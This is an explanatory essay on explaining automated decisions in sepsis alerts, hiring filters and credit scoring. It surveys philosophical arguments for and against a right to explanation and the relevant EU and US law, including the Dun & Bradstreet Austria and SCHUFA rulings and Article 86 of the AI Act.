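# Explaining automated decisions in medicine, hiring and other high-stakes areas: what an explanation should contain and what it is for

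## What is being explained, and to whom?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to help someone make them. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be getting worse, employers to sort job applications, and banks to decide who gets a loan. Most of these systems use a statistical model, fitted by its developers to records of past cases, to make a prediction from the facts on file about a person. Many such models are too large for anyone to understand by reading them, so people call them black boxes. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of computer science concerned with explaining what they do. Philosophers and lawyers also work on it, since the explanation often goes to someone whom a bank or an employer has just turned down.

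An *explanation* is an account of what led to a decision, whether or not the decision was right. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. The *decision maker* is the person or organisation that uses the software's output and is responsible for the result. In practice, it is often hard to say where the decision happened or who made it.

### The stages of a decision

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems builds a sepsis warning model into the electronic medical records it supplies to hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's count of 731 hospitals using the current version in August 2025.

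*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 66 inputs, called features, such as age or a laboratory result. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so 40 does not mean a 40 percent chance of sepsis. Each health system chooses a threshold, and an alert appears when a score rises above it. Hospital policy then determines how alerts are handled, and many hospitals let staff mute them for a while because constant alarms wear people out. Finally, a clinician starts treatment or does not, which is the only one of the five stages (data, score, threshold, policy and action) that the patient experiences directly.

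The later stages matter a good deal. Wong and colleagues looked, in four health systems, for the threshold at which the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If all four set their alarms by that standard, a patient with a score of 30 would set one off in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Atlanta. (Each site had also tuned the model to its own past patients, so the four scores do not come from quite the same formula, which hardly makes them easier to explain.)

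Muting can also make alerts less accurate. Using records from three hospitals around Boston, Tuttle and colleagues simulated a rule that silences alerts for eight hours after one goes off. They measured how well the model separated patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones. Suppose a family asks why nobody came at three in the morning, and the reason is that somebody muted the alert at nine the evening before. An account of the patient's score could be correct in every detail and still not answer the family's question.

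In hiring, different companies often handle different stages. Workday sells recruitment software, and a job seeker named Derek Mobley sued it, alleging that its screening tools discriminate. A federal court let the age claim go forward as a group action in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the court pointed to the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that Workday had argued the system cannot reject anyone unless the employer takes part. Workday pressed the point again in November 2026. In filings that Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes, the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer switches on and configures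 the tools. However the court rules, the vendor can describe how the score was produced and the employer knows how it used the score, so a rejected applicant who hears from only one of them gets an incomplete explanation.

### A score explained, a decision unexplained

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) formally distinguishes prediction from decision. One function turns a person's data into a prediction, and a second turns that prediction, nearly always together with other considerations, into a decision. A bank that predicts whether an applicant will repay also weighs the interest rate and its own business strategy, so two banks with the same prediction can rightly make different decisions. The paper assigns the two functions to separate roles, which in practice often belong to different departments or firms, and concludes that only the whole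 system can be fair or unfair, not the prediction model by itself.

That conclusion seems a little too kind to the people who build models, because someone has to choose what the model predicts, and that choice can be wrong before any decision maker is involved. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, mention the known case of using health costs as a proxy for health needs, which costs may capture badly. But the underlying distinction holds, and it has an easily missed consequence for explanations.

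Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show it with a small example. Take a system with three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is

A + B + (10 × A × C) + (10 × B × C)

and the decision is yes whenever the score reaches 1. For a person with all three, the score is 22. SHAP, a popular method for dividing a score among the inputs, credits C with 10 and A and B with 6 each, so a chart of the result puts C on top. Now take C away. The score drops to 2 and the decision is still yes. In fact C can never change the decision, because it adds to the score only when A or B is present, and either of those is enough for a yes. Only taking away both A and B turns the yes into a no.

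SHAP explains the score correctly here, but the person wanted an explanation of the decision. The example is artificial, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues find the same kind of mismatch in three business cases with real data.

### The readers

What counts as an explanation depends partly on who asks. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank that tells a rejected borrower, "the algorithm outputted a 'no' to your request". This reason is true, but it explains about as much as "because I said so" explains to a child. They argue that an explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question and enable the hearer to act in a more informed way. They say it need not be strictly true, but it must be close to the truth.

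*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the readers by what they know and what they want to do. The table adapts this scheme to medicine and hiring.

| Reader | What the reader knows | What the reader must be able to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject (patient, job applicant) | Their own circumstances; usually little about the field or the software | Understand the outcome, then accept it, work towards a better one or dispute it |
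| Clinician or recruiter | The field, and often the person; little about the software | Decide whether to follow the output in this case |
| Auditor, regulator or court | Something of both | Judge whether the system, or one decision, meets a rule |
| Developer | The software; little about the field | Find faults and repair them |

One person can hold more than one of these roles, as when a developer audits a model.

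The clinician can see the patient and may know facts that never reached the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats an explanation as something computed from the model's inputs and its prediction. The explanation therefore adds no new fact about the patient, and its use must lie in helping the clinician combine the prediction with everything else they know. For example, if a sepsis score is based mostly on a fast pulse, and the clinician knows that the patient has just climbed out of bed, an explanation that identifies the pulse lets the clinician correct for it, which they could not do from the score alone.

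*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which maps these roles onto the European Union's AI Act, describes hospital managers who want clinicians to accept the system and clinicians who need to be able to question it. An explanation that made staff accept good and bad alerts alike would give the managers what they want without helping patients.

Explanations can leave patients out entirely. Dhar and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital that predicts which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The designers sensibly choose to explain the predictions to clinicians, using a bar chart that ranks the factors behind each one. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that this choice risks leaving the patient with little or no explanation.

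### Some terms

A *justification* is an account of why a decision is right or permissible under stated norms. "The posting asks for five years' experience and you have two" explains a rejection. To justify it, the employer would have to add that the job needs five years' experience and that the law allows the requirement. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that current methods mostly supply descriptions and that decision subjects also need justifications. Huang and Grote use the word more narrowly, to mean an organisation's case for using a model at all, taking into account everyone the model will affect.

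An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors that drove the output, and *plausible* if readers find it convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a plausible explanation as one "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", which does not mention the model's actual process. An explanation can have either property without the other. If an applicant's score fell because of a gap in the employment dates, a screening tool might still produce the sentence "limited evidence of teamwork", which is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of several hundred correct weights would be faithful, but few applicants would get anything from it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals. Sun also points out that nobody can observe a language model's decision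 process directly, so researchers have to test for faithfulness indirectly.

A *local* explanation covers one output, and a *global* explanation describes how a model behaves across many cases. Patients and applicants mostly want local ones. An auditor looking for a pattern needs a global one, and a court may well need both.

Some models are readable by design, such as a short decision tree that a person can follow from top to bottom. For a black box, somebody has to produce an explanation afterwards, which researchers call a *post hoc* explanation. Bank regulators often insist on readable models for credit scoring, but these are not always available, particularly where a system combines several models. Even when a model is readable, the explanation still has to cover the threshold and the policy.

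Explanations of single outputs mostly take one of four forms:

- A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. SHAP and another method, LIME, are the best known. In one credit example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the size of the loan adds about 2.5 percent to the estimated chance of default.
- A *counterfactual explanation* describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change: with $5,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan.
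- A *rationale* is a short written statement of reasons that a language model gives for its answer. The model may write it before the answer, after it or along with it.
- A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it answers. Researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers, and its use as an explanation came second.

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a chain of thought does not reliably describe how the model reached its answer, though the steps it gives may be a valid way to get there. It is tempting to take rationales and chains of thought as the model's reasons because they read like a person's.

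### What explanations are for

People ask explanations to do at least four jobs, and success at one is no guarantee of success at another.

Clinicians and recruiters need help following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. With the sepsis threshold at 25, the value Epic recommends for a first evaluation, Tuttle and colleagues counted about six hospital stays with a false alarm for each one with a true alarm. When they judged every prediction separately, they found 24 false alarms for each true one. A clinician who obeyed every alert would treat many patients unnecessarily, and one who ignored them all would lose whatever early warning the model gives. A good explanation would help clinicians tell true alerts from false ones.

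Huang and Grote distinguish two aims of explaining a decision to the person it was made about. *Recourse* is what the person can do to get a better decision in future. Their example is an applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, and can then look for one. *Contestability* means having grounds to demand that a decision already made be reversed. For instance, the applicant might learn that he would have got the interview if he had been white. To contest a decision, Huang and Grote require only enough evidence of a serious possible error to trigger a review, not proof that the decision was wrong.

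A single counterfactual will rarely help a person both to obtain recourse and to contest a decision. Recourse requires features that a person can change, while the features that make a decision open to challenge, such as race, sex and age, are mostly fixed. Advice on recourse also assumes that the decision was sound and that the applicant should adapt, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects an error, and the organisation that holds the information may have good reason to withhold it.

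The remaining purpose of an explanation is *justification*, which requires developers and decision makers to show that a model is reliable and its use legitimate. By contrast, a rejected applicant who contests a decision has to find the fault. Laypeople cannot check a validation study themselves, but on Huang and Grote's account, they can reasonably expect assurance that competent people have done so.

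Huang and Grote assume that the software decides alone, to keep their analysis of contestability manageable. The software in the sepsis case does not decide alone, and Workday says its own tools do not either. When a person makes the final decision, the decision subject also needs to know what that person did with the output, since a clinician or recruiter can misuse a sound score or make up for a bad one.

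## Why would anyone be owed an explanation?

Explaining decisions takes a hospital or an employer time and money, and may mean revealing things the organisation would rather keep private. If patients and applicants have a right to an explanation, the organisation must give one even if it doesn't want to. Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a right. Those who defend it also disagree about where it comes from, which matters in practice because different grounds call for different explanations.

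Two imaginary systems illustrate the differences. One detects a certain cancer in scans more reliably than specialists do. The other picks out good future employees from job applications more reliably than recruiters do. Nobody, including the developers, can say how either system gets from its inputs to its output.

### Knowing the rules

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to find its weakest teachers, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, who taught maths there, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

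*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) builds a general argument on cases like this one. A right limits what decision makers may do, so anyone defending one must show that the limit protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, that nothing else protects it as well, and that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear the burden. The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*. People need to have a say in the rules, plan how to meet them, and get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected, and they can do none of this without knowing the rules. The interest is weightiest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and where those in charge have authority and knowledge that everyone else lacks. Private firms can be such institutions, since few people can manage without work or credit.

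People often need an explanation to object to a decision, even though evidence of wrongdoing alone would be easier to supply. Kyle Behm had little more than such evidence. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a string of service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father used the test result to file a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants would have seen what the score might mean. Someone who loses a job over a credit score is unlikely to know that the employer takes the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a poor one. To object, they need to know why the employer thinks the score matters.

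On this argument, people who want to object or to influence the rules should get the rule that applies and the main reasons for it. People who want to plan should get the rule and reliable generalisations about what tends to lead to success, such as which habits make borrowers likely to repay. Neither group needs a reconstruction of one person's case. Vredenburgh accepts that for a complex model the stated rule may be only approximately true, and proposes free experts to help people use it, much as caseworkers help people who claim welfare.

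Knowing the general rule behind an automated decision can be enough to correct a mistake. Australia's automated welfare-debt system, known as Robodebt, spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the system counted income in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and wrongly sent them debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning how the system had handled their own file.

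Some philosophers sympathetic to the right to an explanation argue that informed self-advocacy cannot establish it without a more basic concept behind it. Huang and Grote count Grant and colleagues (2025) and Dishaw (2025) among them. Dishaw also holds that justifying a decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. A published rule would not be enough. If a clerk enters the wrong employment dates for an applicant, she can learn from the rule that dates count, but not that hers are wrong.

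### Power and the public

Drawing on political philosophy, Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when those people cannot do the same in return. Lazar argues that even power used for good ends threatens freedom, equality and self-government. It must therefore also be used in the right way, within limits and under rules, and by people who have the right to use it.

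The next premise is publicity, which requires that ordinary competent citizens be able to find out whether those who govern them meet these standards. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables, chosen at random by a computer that keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. Lazar argues that if neither of you can establish that the stranger is a constable, the town has failed to give its constables any authority. Citizens can check how power is used only if the powerful can explain what they do, so the powerful owe them that explanation.

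A sceptic could reply that a government might respect every limit on its power, and so be legitimate, without its citizens being able to tell. Lazar thinks this is close to a contradiction. Anyone who disagrees can still accept the weaker point that people cannot hold a government to limits if they cannot check whether it respects them.

Lazar describes the duty as owed mainly to the public, and only partly to the person turned down. An account of the whole system may replace separate explanations of each decision, and it can go to elected representatives where secrecy is really needed. It should cover the rules applied, the data used to train the model, whether similar people got similar treatment, and whether a trivial change in the inputs would have reversed the result. It should also identify the people responsible, show who authorised them, and make explicit the value judgements in the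 design. It doesn't need to include a technical account of the model's inner workings, so even the two imaginary systems could meet most of these requirements.

### Autonomy and shared decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports Vaassen's argument that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. An explanation can help them do this even when they cannot change what led to the decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of an insurer that refuses someone because of an existing illness. A person who knows this can try a different insurer or vote for a different health system. An explanation meant to support autonomy should therefore give the factors that made the difference, including those the person cannot change.

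Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that a public agency must also give people adequate reasons in order to respect them as agents. If so, it may matter who gives the reasons. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, question whether an explanation generated by software can express respect for anyone. An official who has to give reasons to the person affected, even if only in writing, may decide more carefully as a result, but a model is not under that pressure.

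In medicine the patient often takes part in the decision. Chan, whom Buijsman quotes, argues that treating patients effectively and with respect for their dignity "requires being able to explain medical diagnosis or treatment recommendation." The argument is roughly that patients are entitled to weigh a proposed treatment against their own values, and they cannot do so without knowing what the proposal is based on. A doctor who has only a machine's output cannot tell them.

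The last step holds only for some systems. A patient choosing between surgery and waiting mostly needs to know the chances, the side effects and what recovery is like. A doctor may know all this without knowing how the software found the tumour. The argument is more convincing when the software recommends the treatment, because ranking treatments involves a judgment about how much a longer life is worth compared with a more comfortable one.

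The argument from consent may extend from medicine to business. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) defend a right to an explanation from companies, based on trust and connected to informed consent. Lazar doubts that consent can justify much when people have no reasonable alternative to giving it. That doubt seems to apply to job seekers, who can hardly refuse every employer that uses an automated filter.

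### A double standard?

Zerilli and colleagues ask whether people demand a level of transparency from machines that they have never had from one another. Often, not even the doctor or recruiter who made a decision really knows why they reached it, and the reasons people give are frequently after-the-fact rationalisations. If a decision needs a good explanation to be legitimate, many human decisions fail that test too.

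Lazar replies that an institution can explain itself without examining anyone's mind. It can give the procedure, the evidence, the stated rationale and who had the authority to decide, whether or not software was involved. Vredenburgh's argument does not depend on a contrast between people and machines. Its main example is Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom human officials arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge.

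These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but only by greatly expanding the demand for explanation. Plenty of employers give rejected applicants no reasons, with or without software. Taylor concludes that a serious right to explanation would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced, and would mean overhauling banking, medicine, education and government. Taylor does not regard this as a refutation, but it does mean that the case for the right must be very strong. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, add that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than is accepted in similar areas of science policy. That criticism seems fair against anyone who would regulate only the software, but it does not apply to someone who thinks that human bureaucracies should explain their decisions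 too.

### Is a good track record enough?

London, writing in 2019, raised the best-known objection from medicine. Doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. London argues that when causes are so poorly understood, insisting on an explainable system over a more accurate one leaves some diseases undiagnosed and sends other patients for needless tests. Durán and Jongsma support this view with what they call *computational reliabilism*, the theory that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system, whether or not the dose is explained. Their standard of reliability is fairly strict. A system that claims to detect criminality from photographs of faces might do well on a test set but would still fail, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

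The objection assumes that one has to choose between accuracy and explainability, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between them. Where a readable model does equally well, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. But sometimes the opaque model does better, as we assumed the scan reader does.

Lazar replies first that the objection would also justify keeping a wise and kind dictator, whom people have reason to overthrow. His second reply, which seems more useful here, is that medicine has features that other fields often lack. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, and in a decent health system patients have grounds to trust their doctors, who want them to get well. A judge who detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest will never find out what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, an employer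 sees how the people it hired turned out, but not how the people it rejected would have done, so it is much harder to show that the hiring filter is accurate than that the scan reader is.

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, London's view that only results matter. In serious matters a person usually makes the decision with advice from the software, so the relevant measure is their combined accuracy. In one experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants advised by a system that was right 86 percent of the time got 53.9 percent right, against 55.5 percent for a group without it, largely because they stuck to their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements with the system. People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of software. Those whose software was 85 percent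 accurate did worse than those whose software was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

Buijsman argues from this that decision makers need reasons themselves, both to judge when to follow a recommendation and to account later for having done so. Reasons also help the organisation trace and correct its mistakes. But the usual explanation methods have so far done little to improve people's decisions. Buijsman replies that these methods have not made people understand the systems either, and that explanations designed to make an output easier to check have done better in a few studies. This may be right, but then the argument supports explanations that mostly do not exist yet. For someone who cares only about results, it depends on whether such explanations would improve decisions, which is still uncertain, and Buijsman concedes that such a person should prefer an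 opaque system if it led to better decisions.

### Can anyone supply the explanation?

Taylor doubts that people can get the explanations they want for automated decisions. Knowing which factor made the difference is often not enough to judge whether a decision was fair. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long loan history. If loan history matters only because it goes with being rich, the rule is less fair than if the bank treats it as a sign of responsible borrowing, and it may entrench inequality. The applicant therefore needs to know why loan history matters. Taylor argues that software has no reasons, and that asking it for them is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system keeps favouring the rich, people can object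 without knowing how it does so.

Secrecy and ignorance are different obstacles, though, and Taylor allows that people could reasonably ask for reasons if a company became more open. A duty to explain would require that openness. The employer in the imaginary case may not know why the filter prefers one application to another, but it does know what it asked the developers to predict and why it thought that was worth predicting. Huang and Grote also point out that counterfactual explanations are easy to produce without examining a model's inner workings and can, under certain conditions, identify the factors that made the difference.

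Checking outcomes can also miss errors in individual cases. An audit might usefully show that the filter passes men and women at equal rates, but that would not help a man whose CV the software misread. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation, and that most versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or worse than some other means to the same end. Rarity by itself seems a weak reason, since an applicant cannot know beforehand whether hers is one of the rare cases. The claim about other means is harder to answer. If staff re-examined a random sample of rejections, they might catch more errors than explanations would, because they would not depend on applicants to notice them.

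People might also be unable to use an explanation they were given. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo argue that laypeople cannot be expected to have the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to read an algorithmic explanation correctly. Vredenburgh's free experts are one answer. Huang and Grote also argue that people can follow a counterfactual explanation without much difficulty, because between the ages of about five and twelve they learn to reason about what might have happened otherwise. Grote and Paulo's objection is more serious for a chart of feature scores.

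### The scan reader and the hiring filter

The table shows how far each argument extends to the two imaginary systems.

| Ground | Scan reader | Hiring filter | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy | Little for planning; more for correcting errors | Yes, though perhaps not for every rejection | The rule, the reasons for it, and what tends to lead to success |
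| Public legitimacy | If a public service uses it to decide who gets care | If it controls access to many jobs | Rules, data, checks for equal treatment, who authorised and did what |
| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | The factors that made the difference, fixed or not |
| Shared decisions | For the choice of treatment | No; employer and applicant do not decide together | The grounds for the diagnosis, the options and their risks |
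| The decision maker's need for reasons | If a doctor acts on the output | If a recruiter acts on the output | Enough to check this output |

For the scan reader, London's side of the argument is stronger, at least where doctors can confirm the finding in some other way. If a biopsy shows cancer, the biopsy explains the diagnosis, and the patient loses little by not knowing why the software flagged her scan. She should be told that software flagged it, how often the software is right for patients like her, and what the biopsy found. Buijsman describes a sepsis system like this, which suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but leaves the decision to the clinician. Where no second test exists and the treatment is dangerous, the patient has a stronger claim to know more. Even then, she might reasonably choose the unexplained tool if it gave her the best chance.

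An accurate prediction does much less to justify a decision in hiring than in medicine. Suppose a hiring filter correctly predicts that people who care for a sick relative will take more leave, and ranks them lower. A rejected carer can accept the prediction and still object to the rule, but she cannot make that objection unless she knows the rule and the employer's reasons for it. Patients rarely have a complaint of this kind, because they and the hospital both want the diagnosis to be correct.

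Employers don't necessarily owe each rejected applicant a personal explanation. Vredenburgh treats a job as a benefit people compete for, and fair competition requires only that applicants be equally able to learn and meet the criteria. Employers might achieve that by publishing their rule, and owe a fuller explanation when a pattern of rejections suggests discrimination. Vredenburgh leaves open how much of the labour market the right covers. But applicants should have a stronger claim to a personal explanation when many employers buy the same filter, because a single error can then shut someone out of a whole line of work instead of one job.

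An employer could also try to avoid the problem by changing what the filter does. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays high-scoring claims and passes the rest to an employee, who decides without the software's help, so a person can explain every refusal. This would only partly work in hiring, because interviews are limited. An insurer that pays one valid claim can still pay the next, but each interview the filter grants leaves fewer for the applicants a person reviews.

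## What does the law require an explanation to say?

Many organisations already have a legal duty to explain automated decisions, but what they must explain varies. An American lender must state its main reasons for refusing credit, while a European lender may have to describe how it used the applicant's data. From January 2027, a Colorado employer that rejects someone with the help of software will have to describe the software's role, though the statute does not expressly require it to give reasons.

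### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her unable to afford the contract.

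CK's rights came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the effects are legal or similarly serious. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to give her own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, mentions an explanation of the decision. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, and lawyers argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed at all.

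The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK the information. D&B went to court, claiming that trade secrecy covered everything it had not already told her. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough. D&B supplied nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation.

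CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data earned the same value. D&B would also have to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. She had good reason to check it, because according to the information D&B had given her, her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month.

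The CJEU gave its answer on 27 February 2025. It held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The reasoning starts from the right to contest. A person who cannot understand the reasons for a decision is in no position to give her view on it or to challenge it, so the information must be good enough for her to do both. On this basis an organisation has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. (The words come partly from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which have "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic".)

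A company does not meet this standard by handing over its algorithm. The CJEU ruled out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. Much of the expert's list would therefore have failed as an explanation, even though it would have given CK more information. A company must explain which personal data it used and how, even if its system is complicated.

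For profiling of this kind, the judgment says only that a national court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. CK might learn, for example, that D&B would have rated her creditworthy at another address. This counterfactual explanation does not obviously describe a procedure or a principle. CK would know that her address mattered but not why D&B counted it or what else it counted, and the judgment leaves that gap open.

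The word "actually" also makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the profile D&B sent to the operator differed from the one it described to CK, D&B has to explain the difference. The Vienna court also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU answered only that another part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are correct. It did not give her the means to test whether D&B's account of its procedure was true. An unfaithful explanation is therefore unlawful, but the person who receives it may have no way of knowing that it is unfaithful. CK had grounds for suspicion only because her explanation contradicted the result.

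The ruling is firmer on trade secrets. Austrian law had denied access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see and may well let the company keep its formula secret.

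### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, and that condition looks easy to avoid. A credit agency can say that it merely calculates a score, and a bank that uses the score can say that one of its employees made the decision.

The CJEU considered whether a credit score counts as an automated decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. OQ had failed to get a loan and asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Verfassungsblog's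 *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

In practice, the duties therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Otherwise OQ could have received no explanation from either, because the lender could not explain a score it had bought and the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made.

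It is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond credit. An employer that interviews only the top 20 names on a vendor's list surely draws strongly on the ranking, and the vendor might then owe the explanation. A recruiter who reads every application and glances at the ranking probably does not draw strongly on it. A sepsis alert that brings a clinician to the bedside also seems to fall outside the ruling, since the clinician examines the patient before starting treatment. The right to an explanation is therefore weakest where a person plays a real part in the decision.

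### Two newer European rights

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* can apply even when a decision is only partly automated. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, if the effects on a person are legal or similarly significant and she thinks they have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must provide the explanation, so a rejected job applicant would go to the employer and not the vendor.

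Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, except those that run critical infrastructure. Most clinical software is not on the list. A program that reads scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, which puts it under Annex I, and Article 86 does not cover Annex I. Annex III does include systems that triage emergency patients. Article 86 could therefore give a right to an explanation to a patient whom triage software placed too low in the queue, but not to one whose tumour a scan-reading program missed.

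The right's start date is hard to determine. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those duties, which include telling people that a high-risk system is being used on them, now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

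The amendment does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter and so appears to have applied since August 2026. But the amendment does postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An employer could argue that Article 86 therefore has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that the article refers to a list that already exists.

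The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more in the long run. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to the companies that make or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully on the market in time, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Read literally, this means an employer could buy a hiring filter in 2029 and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, provided the vendor had first sold it in 2026 and had not changed the design significantly since. Software rarely stays the same for that long, so disputes are likely to be about what counts as a significant change. Despite the exemption, public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030.

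Borrowers have a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a bank employee makes the final decision. Borrowers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

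### Principal reasons in American credit law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting an applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. A bank whose only stated reason was that its algorithm rejected the applicant would therefore be breaking the law.

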